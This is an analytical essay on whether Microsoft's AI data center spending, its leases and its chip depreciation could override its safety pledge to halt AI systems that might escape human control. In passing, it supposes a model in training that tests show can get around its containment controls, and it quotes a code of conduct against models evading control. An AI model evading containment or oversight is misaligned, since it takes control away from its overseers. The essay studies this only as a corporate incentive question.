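# Do Microsoft's AI data center commitments force it to keep racing, whatever its safety doctrine says?

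## Background: Microsoft's data center spending, its safety doctrine and what lock-in would mean

Microsoft, best known for Windows and Office, also runs Azure, a cloud business that rents computing power to other firms. Azure has made Microsoft one of the four biggest builders of data centers, along with Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, and Meta. The industry calls companies of this size hyperscalers. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, put the four companies' combined capital expenditure (capex) for 2026 at more than $700 billion, most of it for data centers. Capex is money spent on assets that last more than a year.

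Microsoft also develops its own AI models in a division called Microsoft AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, now part of Google, heads the division. Since late 2025, he has said publicly that Microsoft will build very advanced AI only if the systems stay contained and under human control, and that it will stop work on any system that might not. Below, "the doctrine" refers to this position.

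The spending and the doctrine may conflict. A company that has bought a lot of equipment has to earn money from it, and halting a promising model could mean giving up some of that money. When Bloomberg (2025) interviewed Suleyman about the doctrine, the interviewer cited an industry watcher's suggestion that it might clash with Microsoft's need to justify its investment in AI. A strong form of this worry is that Microsoft is already locked in. Lock-in means that past commitments make a later change of course so costly that a firm will not choose it, even when its own stated principles call for it. Here, the current course is racing, which means advancing AI at a pace set by competitors rather than by one's own judgement of what is safe.

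### What the money buys

A data center is a building full of computers, with the power, cooling and network links they need. An AI data center differs mostly in its chips. Besides the general-purpose processors (CPUs) found in any server, it has large numbers of graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once.

These chips are used for training and inference. Training builds a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its output improves. Inference runs the finished model for users, for instance when someone asks Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, a question. Microsoft earns nothing directly from training its own models. It earns revenue when customers pay for inference, or when another company rents the chips for either purpose.

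Microsoft spends money on a data center well before it earns any from it. It has to secure land and electricity and put up a building, or sign a long lease with a developer who will, before it can install the chips and sell their use. In October 2025, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that for several years the company had been short of places to plug in chips, and not really of the chips themselves, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. Some of the leases it signs for those places run for up to 20 years.

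Microsoft has to recover the cost of a data center's chips much faster than the cost of its land and buildings. It classes processors and similar equipment as short-lived assets, which wear out or go out of date within a few years. Land and buildings are long-lived assets, and Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that Hood described them as supporting the business for 15 years and beyond. That longer life also makes them harder to abandon. CRN reported that Hood's approach to the chips is to match their life to the length of the customer contracts they serve, which lowers the risk of buying too many.

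Microsoft's spending has shifted towards chips. In July to September 2025, about half of the $34.9 billion it spent went to CPUs and GPUs, according to figures in Directions on Microsoft. A year later, the share was roughly three quarters of $45.2 billion, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Spending on short-lived assets such as these chips about doubled, from some $17 billion to $34 billion, while spending on long-lived assets fell from about $17 billion to $11 billion. Higher memory prices explain part of the rise, and a change in lease accounting (below) probably explains part of the fall, so the shift is not good evidence that Microsoft has lost interest in buildings.

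The shift's effect on lock-in is also unclear. Microsoft can stop ordering chips much faster than it can get out of a 20-year lease, which suggests more freedom. But the chips it already owns lose their value sooner, which gives it a reason to keep them in use now.

### How much Microsoft spends

Microsoft's fiscal year ends on June 30, so fiscal 2026 ran from July 2025 to June 2026. The longest consistent spending series is the cash Microsoft paid for property and equipment, reported in the cash flow statement of its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. The percentages are simple division.

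| Fiscal year | Cash paid for property and equipment | Cash from operations | Share of that cash | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $44.5 billion | $118.5 billion | 38% | $245.1 billion |
| 2025 | $64.6 billion | $136.2 billion | 47% | $281.7 billion |
| 2026 | $115.9 billion | $182.9 billion | 63% | $331.8 billion |

Microsoft's spending on property and equipment rose to 2.6 times its earlier level in two years, while revenue grew by 35%. The spending totals include offices and ordinary cloud servers, so they overstate what Microsoft spends on AI alone. Microsoft issued no new debt in fiscal 2025 or 2026 and paid for the build-out from its own earnings while still returning money to shareholders, which suggests that it is not under its creditors' control. It does owe money on leases, which work much like debt.

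Leases are also why Microsoft's headline capex differs from its cash figures. Headline capex includes finance leases, which accountants treat as purchases on credit because they give the tenant the use of an asset for most of its life. It leaves out operating leases, which accountants treat as rent. Microsoft (2026) told investors on its July earnings call that capex for April to June 2026 was $41 billion, mostly made up of $35.8 billion in cash and $5.6 billion in finance leases. Neither headline capex nor the cash figure includes leases that have not yet commenced, where Microsoft has signed for a site but cannot use it yet. Microsoft discloses the total for these leases only in a note to its accounts.

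In July 2026, Microsoft began to assume that its buildings last 25 years instead of 15, which moved the line between the two kinds of lease. A 15-year lease covers all of a building's life under the old assumption but only three fifths of it under the new one, so more of Microsoft's future leases will count as rent and drop out of capex. Hood said on the July call that the change lowered expected capex for calendar 2026 to about $175 billion, and that the underlying plans were the same. A lower capex figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Microsoft is building less.

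In July to September 2026, the latest quarter reported, Microsoft's capex was $45.2 billion, below its forecast of more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*). Herrera reports that Hood attributed the shortfall to outside suppliers delivering some capacity late, not to caution about AI, and said demand still exceeded supply. She expected capex of more than $50 billion in the last three months of the year and about $170 billion for calendar 2026.

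Customers have so far bought the capacity Microsoft builds. Azure revenue grew by 48% in the same quarter, and Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results put its commercial remaining performance obligation, the contracted revenue from business customers for services it has not yet delivered, at $677 billion. Microsoft also has large contractual obligations of its own.

### What the doctrine commits Microsoft to

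*Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) is the main text of Microsoft's safety doctrine. The essay was published on 6 November 2025 to announce a new research team. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence is AI that goes far beyond that level. Suleyman argues that nobody yet has a reassuring answer for how to contain a superintelligence (secure and control it) or align it (make it care enough about people not to harm them). A system that keeps improving itself makes this harder, because the work of containing it never ends.

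Suleyman proposes "humanist superintelligence", by which he means systems aimed at particular problems, with limits on how far they can act on their own. His leading example is medical diagnosis. He argues that a set of specialised systems would deliver most of the benefits and be easier to contain than one system that beats humans at everything. He rejects talk of a race to AGI and puts avoiding harm ahead of acceleration, but he still wants to move quickly. His essay ends with a recruitment pitch that mentions the team's new cluster of advanced Nvidia chips. In an interview the same week, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), he called himself an accelerationist who was willing to give up some capability to keep people in control. He also told Fortune (2025) that the new team would not stop Microsoft from innovating quickly.

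The essay contains no promise to stop. Its closest statement is that Microsoft is not building superintelligence "at any cost, with no limits". Suleyman made the promise in the December interview with Bloomberg, saying that Microsoft will not "continue to develop a system that has the potential to run away from us" until it can prove that the system will remain safe. He also agreed that Microsoft would hold back the release of a superintelligent tool until it was confident of controlling it, and called containment and alignment "red lines".

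The two commitments would cost Microsoft different things. If it stopped developing a model, it would abandon the training run and whatever the model might have earned later. If it held back a finished model, it would forgo sales to customers who may already be waiting for it. The first commitment is stricter because it applies before there is a product to sell.

Suleyman did not say what would count as proof, who would judge it, or whether anyone outside his division could order a halt, so it is unclear how strict the pledge would be in practice. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) paraphrases it more loosely, saying Microsoft would halt the work if it posed a threat to people. A potential to escape control is a much lower bar for halting than an actual threat, and a company under pressure could be expected to prefer the higher bar.

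Suleyman did name three abilities that would raise the level of risk in an AI system: setting its own goals, improving its own code, and acting autonomously. In December 2025 he saw no sign of systems improving themselves or operating autonomously, and expected such abilities to emerge within five or perhaps ten years. Yet on the July 2026 earnings call Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, promoted "Autopilots", which he described as autonomous, long-running agents, and tools that give customers' agents self-improvement loops. These products are presumably far from what Suleyman had in mind. But the overlap in vocabulary suggests that his three abilities come in degrees, and Suleyman has not said at what degree Microsoft would stop.

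In September 2026 Microsoft added a code of conduct for its own models. As 陆 describes it, the models should not resist or evade human control, start pursuing goals independently, or go beyond what users have authorised. The code covers how a model should behave but does not settle when Microsoft would give up a model.

The doctrine is also limited because Suleyman's pledge covers only systems that Microsoft develops. Microsoft also sells access to other companies' models. On the July call, Nadella said its catalogue had more than 11,000 models, including the latest from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic. If one of those companies built a system that might escape control, the pledge would not require Microsoft to stop supplying the computing power.

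### Why the doctrine appeared when it did

Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI and has long relied on its models. Until October 2025, their agreement barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. A revised agreement allows Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, Windows Central reported. Suleyman announced his superintelligence team within weeks.

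So Microsoft promised restraint and began trying to reach the frontier at the same time. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Suleyman told the Financial Times that Microsoft had to develop its own models at the "absolute frontier", using gigawatt-scale computing power, as quoted in OODA Loop's *Mustafa Suleyman plots AI ‘self-sufficiency’ as Microsoft loosens OpenAI ties*.

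The timing also limits how much anyone can learn from the record so far. In November 2025 Suleyman told Axios, in *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), that his team would need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models. By October 2026 Nadella was describing a more modest goal. According to 东方财富网's *微软财报会实录* (2026), a Chinese translation of that month's earnings call, he wants the in-house models to match the leading models within three to six months of release, at far lower training cost. A company that far behind the leaders will rarely be the first to encounter a dangerous capability, so Microsoft may never have had occasion to use its own stop rule.

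### Three claims about what the spending does

The claim that Microsoft's data centers force it to race can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The weakest claim, the *revenue claim*, is that the spending creates pressure to earn revenue, and it is close to certain. Microsoft spreads the cost of equipment over the years it expects to use it, and this charge, called depreciation, arrives each year whether or not anyone rents the machines. Microsoft's depreciation and similar charges rose from $21.0 billion in fiscal 2024 to $38.5 billion in fiscal 2026. Investors add to the pressure. Herrera describes them as eager for proof that Microsoft's AI products bring in solid revenue.

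The stronger *capability claim* is that the spending creates pressure to make models more capable. This is true only if customers want better AI than they have now, and want it enough that Microsoft could not fill its data centers by selling today's models more widely or at lower prices. The pressure might also fall on other companies. If OpenAI and Anthropic supply the advances, Microsoft can earn money by renting them data center capacity without improving its own models.

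The *override claim*, that the spending would prevail over the doctrine if the two conflicted, matters most for safety. Such a conflict may not have arisen yet, so any evidence has to be indirect. This is also the only one of the three claims that amounts to lock-in, because a company can feel a pressure for years without giving way to it.

A clear-headed board deciding whether to continue or stop would weigh the payments Microsoft still owes and the revenue it would lose by stopping. It would ignore the money already spent, which is gone either way, so the size of the spending alone doesn't settle whether Microsoft has to continue. But boards are not always clear-headed, and executives who have championed an investment may find it hard to let part of it go to waste.

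A hypothetical example shows how the revenue claim can be true while the override claim is false. Suppose Microsoft has spent $10 billion on a site, with $3 billion going to a building that will last 25 years and $7 billion to chips that will last five. Depreciation is $120 million a year for the building and $1.4 billion for the chips, before electricity and wages, so Microsoft needs paying customers. It rents out four fifths of the chips and uses the rest to train its own new model. Halfway through training, tests suggest that the model can get around the controls meant to contain it.

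If Microsoft halted training under its doctrine, a fifth of the site's chips would sit idle, at a cost of $280 million a year. But if customers are still queuing for capacity, as Hood says they are now, Microsoft could rent them those chips or use the chips to run older models it already considers safe. A model in training earns nothing, so either use would raise the site's revenue in the short run, and the pressure to earn money would favour halting.

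The example relies on fungible capacity, meaning computing power that a company can move between customers, models and uses. Microsoft says it has plenty. Hood called the infrastructure "pretty fungible" on the July call, and in October Nadella described a fleet that Microsoft can shift between Azure customers and its own products as demand requires. But both were talking about commercial uses, and sites designed for very large training runs, such as Microsoft's Fairwater sites, might be harder to convert.

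It also relies on the queue. Asked in July how Microsoft would cope with a glut of data centers, Hood replied that if demand changed, it would slow its chip purchases and could alter the timing of much of its building work. That is good evidence of flexibility when customers disappear. But a safety halt might come while customers are still there and asking for the very model that Microsoft has stopped. If they would pay only for the newest models, and a rival had one ready, the idle fifth of the site would be the smallest part of the cost, because Microsoft could also lose the customers who rent the other four fifths. The same $10 billion site would then be a reason to carry on.

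## The view that the spending compels Microsoft to keep racing

The view that Microsoft is locked in rests on the possibility that customers would not settle for an older model. In its strongest form, the argument is a chain of five steps:

1. Once Microsoft has built a data center and installed the chips, their cost is fixed. Selling less computing does not reduce it.
2. The chips lose value every month, whether or not anyone uses them.
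3. Microsoft therefore has to fill the capacity while the chips are still worth something.
4. Buyers pay most for the best models, and for the computing that runs them.
5. Today's best model will soon be ordinary, so Microsoft's revenue depends on capability continuing to rise.

The first three steps support the revenue claim, and the last two support the capability claim. If all five hold, halting a promising model would threaten the income that pays for the data centers, and managers who answer to shareholders might well find a reason to continue developing it. The inference about managers is the override claim, which needs separate support.

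### Who makes the argument

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that the capital behind AI companies will not let them slow down, because it is a bet on speed and "the part already built cannot be taken back". Its example is Anthropic, which signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, according to an estimate the paper cites.

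They make the point in only one paragraph of a paper mainly about who has the authority to halt AI work, and they also say that each company can slow its own pace. They probably mean that the pressure to keep racing is strong, not that stopping is impossible. Anthropic is also more exposed than Microsoft because it sells little besides AI models, while Microsoft would still have Office subscriptions and ordinary cloud services if it stopped developing AI models.

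Other writers support individual steps of the argument, mostly for the industry as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) supports the second step, pointing out that short-lived equipment makes a building boom a lasting expense. If demand for computing has risen permanently, companies must keep replacing their chips rapidly.

On the third step, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the spending can continue only if AI brings in far more revenue. It cited projections that Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle would all have negative free cash flow in 2027. Free cash flow is the cash left after a company has paid its expenses and bought its equipment. By the figures above, Microsoft had about $67 billion left in fiscal 2026, so the projection implies a large drop. Negative free cash flow would also give outsiders more influence, because Microsoft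 would have to draw on savings or raise money. Microsoft warns in its annual report that its ability to fund the build-out depends on its cash flow and on obtaining finance on acceptable terms.

The same annual report offers some support for the fourth step. In it, Microsoft warns that customers may buy less if they see no significant new functionality in its latest products, and that AI prices could fall through commoditization, where rival products become so alike that buyers choose mainly on price. To avoid commoditization, a company would have to keep its products ahead. But this is weak evidence of what buyers will pay for a better model, because risk warnings list whatever might go wrong, and the one about functionality covers everything Microsoft sells.

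A comparison by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, fits the first three steps better than the fourth. Fortune (2026) quotes him likening the hyperscalers to airlines, which have high expenses, small margins and intense competition, and depend on other companies' hardware. An airline also has to fill seats on planes it has already paid for, but it usually does so by cutting fares, and airliners are no faster than they were fifty years ago. High fixed costs can push a company to cut prices as easily as to improve its product.

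### What an idle year costs

Microsoft's accounting policy roughly indicates how fast the loss of value described in the second step happens. Microsoft assumes that servers and network equipment have a useful life of two to six years, according to Hudson Labs, a financial research company that quotes the annual report. In July 2022, Microsoft raised its estimate from four years to six because, it said, software had made the equipment more efficient and technology had advanced.

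Suppose Microsoft buys $1 billion of servers and spreads the cost evenly over their expected life. Depreciation would be about $167 million a year with a six-year life, $250 million with a four-year life and $500 million with a two-year life. The 2022 change from four years to six therefore cut the yearly charge on such a purchase by a third, but it didn't make ageing chips more attractive to customers.

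The depreciation charge is not itself the cost of leaving the servers idle, because Microsoft records it either way. Idleness costs the revenue that the servers would have earned, minus any running costs that Microsoft saves by switching them off. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a paper on whether AI is a financial bubble, gives a simple condition for the revenue that AI equipment must earn each year to pay for itself:

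revenue ≥ (purchase cost ÷ useful life) + running costs + (cost of capital × capital invested)

The last term is the return that investors could have earned by putting their money elsewhere. If, for illustration, running costs were $60 million a year and the cost of capital were 8%, the servers would have to earn $167 million + $60 million + $80 million, or $307 million, to break even in the first year. If they stood idle all year, Microsoft would save at most the $60 million in running costs, leaving it at least $247 million short of breaking even.

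An idle year probably costs more early in a chip's life than late in it, because the rent a chip can earn falls as better ones arrive. If rents fell by a quarter each year, the first of the six years would bring in about 30% of the servers' lifetime revenue and the last about 7%. Straight-line depreciation assigns 17% of the cost to each year. A safety review that kept new chips idle for a year could therefore cost much more than the accounts show.

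For a company of Microsoft's size, $247 million is still a small sum. Microsoft (2026) reported operating income of $40.6 billion for April to June 2026, or about $446 million a day. An idle year for these servers would cost just over half a day's operating income.

The difficulty comes from how fast the purchases accumulate. Based on the figures in Yicai's report, Microsoft spent about $34 billion on short-lived assets in July to September 2026. Spread over six years, those purchases would add $5.7 billion a year to depreciation. If Microsoft kept buying at the same rate, the yearly charge on these assets would reach $136 billion after six years. In fiscal 2026, depreciation and similar charges on everything it owned came to $38.5 billion. Revenue would have to grow a great deal to keep up, which is the best case for the third step. But most of that future charge would come from chips Microsoft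 has not yet bought.

### Sunk and avoidable costs

The main objection is that money already spent should not count. Economists call it a sunk cost because a company cannot get it back whatever it does next. Only avoidable costs, which the company escapes by stopping, should be weighed against future revenue.

In the example, the $1 billion is sunk, except for what Microsoft could get by selling the servers. Microsoft can still avoid the $60 million a year for running them and the price of replacing them. On this reasoning, the purchase gives Microsoft no reason to finish training a dangerous model. The short life of the chips also seems to give Microsoft some freedom, because every few years it has to decide again whether to buy and can decide not to.

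Signed leases and purchase orders are harder to classify. Microsoft has not yet paid the money, but if it cannot avoid paying, a rational board would treat the payments as sunk too. How much of Microsoft's commitment is unavoidable depends on the terms of the contracts.

Training is an avoidable cost as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by independent experts, estimates that the computing for a current frontier training run costs about $500 million, and cites projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. A company that stops a run halfway through avoids the remaining cost, or can rent out the chips it would have used. The report also says companies may sharply cut spending on larger training runs if the investment fails to produce revenue, which could slow the growth of capability.

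Hsiao (2026) argues in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* that a coordinated slowdown could give the AI labs some financial relief. The labs have to pay for successive rounds of research while also securing the infrastructure to serve more customers. Hsiao adds that public evidence does not establish that cost pressure prompted the labs' September 2026 calls for a slower pace.

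The objection defeats the crude version of the argument, that Microsoft must keep racing because it has already spent so much. But past spending may still affect later choices, and research in economics, business strategy and psychology gives three reasons to think it does.

### Installed capacity makes further sales cheaper

The first reason applies even if nobody makes a mistake. Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, a working paper published as a journal article in 1980, modelled a market with one established company and one possible entrant. The established company first installs capacity irreversibly. The entrant then sees that capacity and decides whether to enter.

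Let k be the established company's capacity and x its output. Each unit of capacity costs r to install, each unit of output costs w to produce, and f stands for other fixed costs. As long as output stays within capacity, the company's total cost is:

f + rk + wx

Each additional unit therefore costs the established company only w until output reaches k. Beyond k, it has to add capacity, so each further unit costs w + r. The entrant has installed nothing, so it pays for both capacity and production from its first unit. The established company will rationally produce more than it would have without the capacity, and an entrant that can see this may stay out.

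In the server example, running the servers costs $60 million a year (w) and owning them costs $247 million a year (r). Before buying, Microsoft needs to expect at least $307 million a year in revenue. After buying, it gains by renting the servers out for anything above $60 million a year. Because it correctly ignores the sunk $247 million, it will accept prices too low to have justified the purchase. The rule about sunk costs therefore supports the third step of the chain, even though it seemed to refute the chain.

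Later choices can still go either way, because the result depends on how much of the cost is sunk. Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, had already argued that capacity deters rivals partly because it is irreversible, but that a company might leave some of it unused as long as no rival enters. Ramey, in *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction*, added fixed costs that a company can avoid by leaving the market. With these costs, an entrant with enough capacity can drive out the established company, which usually has to build less at the start to prevent this. Microsoft faces large costs of this kind because it must replace its chips every few years to stay in the business, so its data centers probably commit it less firmly than a hydroelectric dam of the same price would commit a power company.

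Dixit's model also does not establish the fourth step. Higher output in the model means more of the same product, and the company has no reason to improve it.

The same reasoning applies to training. Once Microsoft owns a cluster of chips, another training run costs it electricity, staff time and the rent that the chips would otherwise have earned. Training is expensive while customers are queuing, because that rent is high. If the queue disappeared, the rent would fall and training would become cheap. Spare capacity might therefore encourage Microsoft to attempt more ambitious models just when its AI business was weakest. The spending could lead to more capable models in this way, but only if Microsoft had a glut of computing capacity, which it does not have at present.

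### Assets that are hard to resell

Pankaj Ghemawat, a scholar of business strategy, offered another explanation in his book *Commitment* (1991). He argued that companies keep to a strategy for years because it rests on assets that are durable, specialised and hard to trade. A company that can sell an asset for nearly what it is worth to the company can change strategy at little cost. If the asset is worth much less to everyone else, the company loses the difference when it changes strategy.

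Suppose that after a year Microsoft could either earn another $800 million from the $1 billion of servers, after running costs, by keeping to its current plan, or sell them for $500 million. Abandoning the plan and selling would cost it $300 million. A rational board has to count that future loss, whatever Microsoft originally paid for the servers.

Microsoft (2026) reported property and equipment of $283.2 billion at the end of March 2026, up from $205.0 billion nine months earlier. These figures are what Microsoft paid, less depreciation, and do not measure what the assets would sell for.

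AI data centers tie Microsoft to selling AI computing far more tightly than to making its own models more capable. A hall built with the power and cooling for AI chips would make a poor office or warehouse. But if Microsoft halted work on a model for safety reasons, it could still use the hall to run other models, or another AI company could use it.

Resale values would also depend on who else was selling. If Microsoft halted alone, competitors short of capacity might pay well for its chips, but if a slump or safety scare stopped the whole industry, there would be few buyers. Microsoft would therefore probably lose the most on resale when it had the least reason to fear that a rival would overtake it.

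### Escalation of commitment

The remaining explanation does not assume that companies are rational. It is escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one is responsible for choosing it. Research on it began with Barry Staw's experiment in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976).

Staw asked business students to play an executive at a fictional company with falling earnings. They chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would receive an extra $10 million for research and development. Staw then showed them invented results for the next five years. Half of the students saw their chosen division recover while the other declined, and half saw the opposite. The students then divided another $20 million between the two divisions. A second group saw the same results and divided the $20 million, but was told that someone else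 had made the first choice.

*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports on 119 students who had made the first choice themselves. After bad results, they put 64.8% of the new money, or about $13 million, into the division they had chosen, compared with 46.0%, or about $9 million, after good results. The bias was weaker among students who had inherited someone else's decision.

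Later attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. Armstrong and colleagues ran seven comparisons with 365 business students, who made decisions about advertising and product design. In five of the seven, people gave slightly less to their original choice when it was failing, and in the other two the difference was small enough to be due to chance. On average, people reinvested 54.1% after bad results and about 55% after good ones.

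Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, used Staw's original scenario in Polish, also with 365 people. Participants gave more money to the division that was doing well, and it made no detectable difference who had made the first choice. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw.

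The original design also has a flaw that replication can't fix. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students didn't have enough information to work out which division was the better investment, so the experiment could show that they chose differently after bad news, but not that they chose wrongly.

The broader literature is more favourable to the idea. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles, 2012) is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of earlier studies. It reviewed more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money and time. *The psychology of project termination*, published by the Project Management Institute, draws on the same review to identify the three causes of escalation that researchers have studied most: the money already spent, the wish to justify oneself and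 how close the project is to completion.

That evidence deserves more weight than any single experiment, but journals' preference for positive results can skew a meta-analysis, and experiments in which students divide imaginary money are weak evidence of how a board of directors would behave. It seems reasonable to treat escalation as a real risk whose size at a company like Microsoft is unknown.

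Customers want more data center capacity than Microsoft can supply, so the data centers themselves are not failing projects. A model that failed its containment tests late in training would be a failing project. Microsoft would already have spent most of the money, the executives responsible would have championed the model, and it would be nearly finished, so all three causes of escalation would be present. Armstrong and colleagues mention earlier studies in which escalation decreased as bad news kept coming, which suggests that the temptation to continue would be greatest after the first alarming test.

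Managers might also continue because it serves their own interests, even though it hurts the company. Armstrong and colleagues note that a manager whose future depends on avoiding bad decisions may support a project until it succeeds. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI risk, believes that investors create a similar problem for chief executives. He told Fortune (2026) that the heads of the main AI companies want to "disarm", but that if one company did so alone, rivals would quickly take its place and its investors would immediately oust its chief executive.

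Russell's claim is a prediction about investors, and it should apply less strongly to Microsoft than to a company that sells only AI. Microsoft's shareholders also own profitable businesses that halting one model would leave intact. But they might react badly if they believed the halt would leave the new data centers without enough customers.

### Which steps evidence can settle

Most of the chain depends on facts about Microsoft and its customers, though some of them are easier to establish than others.

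| Step | What would have to be true | Can evidence settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Costs are fixed | Microsoft cannot cancel, defer or resell most of what it has built and signed for | Largely, from contract terms, lease disclosures and past cancellations |
| 2. Chips lose value whether used or not | Rents and resale prices fall quickly as chips age | Yes, from market prices; the accounting life is only Microsoft's estimate |
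| 3. Microsoft has to fill the capacity | Idle capacity would cost more than Microsoft is willing to bear | Partly; the cost is measurable, but the company's tolerance for it is a judgement |
| 4. Buyers pay most for the best models | Older or cheaper models would not fill the same capacity at a good enough price | Partly; prices and usage show what buyers choose now, but not what they would accept after a halt |
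| 5. Revenue depends on rising capability | Microsoft's income would suffer if capability stopped rising, even if it could sell other companies' models | Partly; contracts show how much it relies on other companies' models, but future demand is a forecast |

Contracts and prices can show how much a halt would cost Microsoft, but its leaders would decide whether that cost overrides its safety doctrine. The closest available evidence of what they would decide is how they have acted when caution would have cost less.

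## The view that Microsoft can still slow down or stop

The people who run Microsoft's spending say they can slow it down. They gave their fullest explanation on the July 2026 earnings call, when Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler asked how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had built too many data centers or bought too many chips. Amy Hood gave most of the answer and Satya Nadella added to it. Both had reason to sound reassuring because investors were worried about this risk, so their answers are best read alongside Microsoft's own figures and their other statements.

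### Hood's answer on overbuilding

Hood first pointed to chips. According to Microsoft's transcript of the call, she said most capex now goes to CPUs and GPUs, which have relatively short lead times, and that Microsoft would "just slow down" the purchases if demand changed. In April to June 2026, short-lived assets made up about two thirds of the $41 billion in capex. Buying half as many would have saved Microsoft nearly $14 billion that quarter, when its free cash flow was $19.6 billion. But slower buying only limits growth, and doesn't reduce the number of chips Microsoft already owns or release it from orders that suppliers can hold it to.

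Hood's next protection was to order the expensive components late. She spoke of being able to "late bind" them, which means that Microsoft can put up a building first and decide afterwards when to fill it. On the October 2025 earnings call, she said that large customer contracts have delivery dates spread over time and that Microsoft doesn't need the chips and storage until the contracts start (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft can therefore check on a customer before it spends most of the money. Quick installation makes late ordering more practical, and Nadella said in July that Microsoft had nearly halved the time between a GPU's delivery and its first use in the largest regions.

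Hood also called the investment in land and buildings "quite flexible". She said it is a smaller part of the total cost and that Microsoft can change the timing of much of it, or stagger the installation of chips inside. She did not say that Microsoft could get out of a lease it had signed. Nine months earlier, in October 2025, she had defended such sites by saying that they last 15 to 20 years and that she was highly confident Microsoft would need all of them over that period. If she is right, a bad year or two would not matter much, but Microsoft would still be paying for the sites during those years.

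The last protection was the variety of demand for Microsoft's data centers, which serve customers in different countries, industries and types of business as well as Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot. On the July call, Hood said that nearly 90% of Microsoft's $214 billion in cloud revenue for fiscal 2026 came from customers other than frontier model companies. Microsoft is clearly less dependent on the AI labs than a company that rents chips to only a few of them. But cloud revenue includes Office subscriptions and ordinary storage, so the figure is little help in judging who would rent idle AI chips.

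A varied customer base also helps most when the trouble is limited to one customer or industry, since others could take the unused capacity. But if businesses everywhere decided that AI was not worth the price, customers in different industries would cut back together, and Microsoft's own AI products would probably lose users too.

Hood's October claim that the chips last about as long as the contracts they serve fits less well with Microsoft's figures. Microsoft's contracted business had an average duration of about two years at the time, and 2.3 years by July 2026. Microsoft depreciates servers over two to six years, so a typical contract could end well before the chips wear out. The comparison is rough because the average covers everything Microsoft sells to businesses, and contracts for large blocks of AI computing may well run longer.

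### Does buying more chips make it easier to slow down?

Hood's case depends heavily on the shift towards short-lived assets. The shares below come from Microsoft's earnings calls for the first two quarters and from 陆's report for the last. The dollar amount for each kind of asset is its share multiplied by total capex.

| Quarter ending | Capex | Short-lived share | Short-lived assets | Long-lived assets |
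|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $34.9 billion | About half | $17 billion | $17 billion |
| June 2026 | $41 billion | About two thirds | $27 billion | $14 billion |
| September 2026 | $45.2 billion | About three quarters | $34 billion | $11 billion |

On these figures, slowing down has become easier. Halving chip purchases would have cut capex by a quarter in September 2025 and by three eighths a year later.

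The July 2026 change in lease accounting may explain some of the increase. Microsoft's finance leases came to $5.6 billion in the June quarter. If capex in the September quarter excluded leases of the same value, adding them back would lower the short-lived share to about two thirds, the same as in June. Microsoft would then have no more freedom to slow down than before, because it would owe the rent on those buildings whether or not the leases counted as capex.

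The need to keep replacing chips has the opposite effect, and how soon it would matter depends on the chips' age. Suppose a company has bought chips for six years, spending 50% more each year, and every chip lasts six years. If it stopped buying, it would lose about 5% of its chips (by cost) in the first year and about 23% over three years. A company that had spent the same amount every year would lose 17% in the first year and 50% over three years.

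Microsoft is probably closer to the first company, because its spending has grown so quickly. It could probably stop buying chips for a year, which is long enough to be useful for a safety investigation, and still serve nearly all of its current customers. Competitors that kept buying would gain an advantage, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity and would let them charge less or train larger models. A pause of three or four years would be much harder to sustain, and Microsoft would then face an enormous bill for replacements.

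### Nadella's caution about capacity

Nadella has warned about overbuilding since at least February 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in *Satya Nadella — Microsoft’s AGI plan & quantum breakthrough*. Patel asked why Microsoft was spending $80 billion and not $800 billion if AI might transform the world economy. Nadella replied that supply and demand had to match at some point, and that he used Microsoft's inference revenue as a check on how much to build. When Patel observed that railway builders had not waited for ticket sales, Nadella answered that a lot of money had been lost.

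In the same interview he predicted that "there will be overbuild", and said he was thrilled that Microsoft would be leasing a lot of capacity in 2027 and 2028, because all the building would bring prices down. This plan to lease cheaply from companies that had built too much would put less of Microsoft's own money at risk, but would not necessarily leave it with less AI. The cheap leases are still only a forecast. In July 2026 Hood cited spot market prices, which buyers pay for immediate supply, as a sign of how scarce capacity was.

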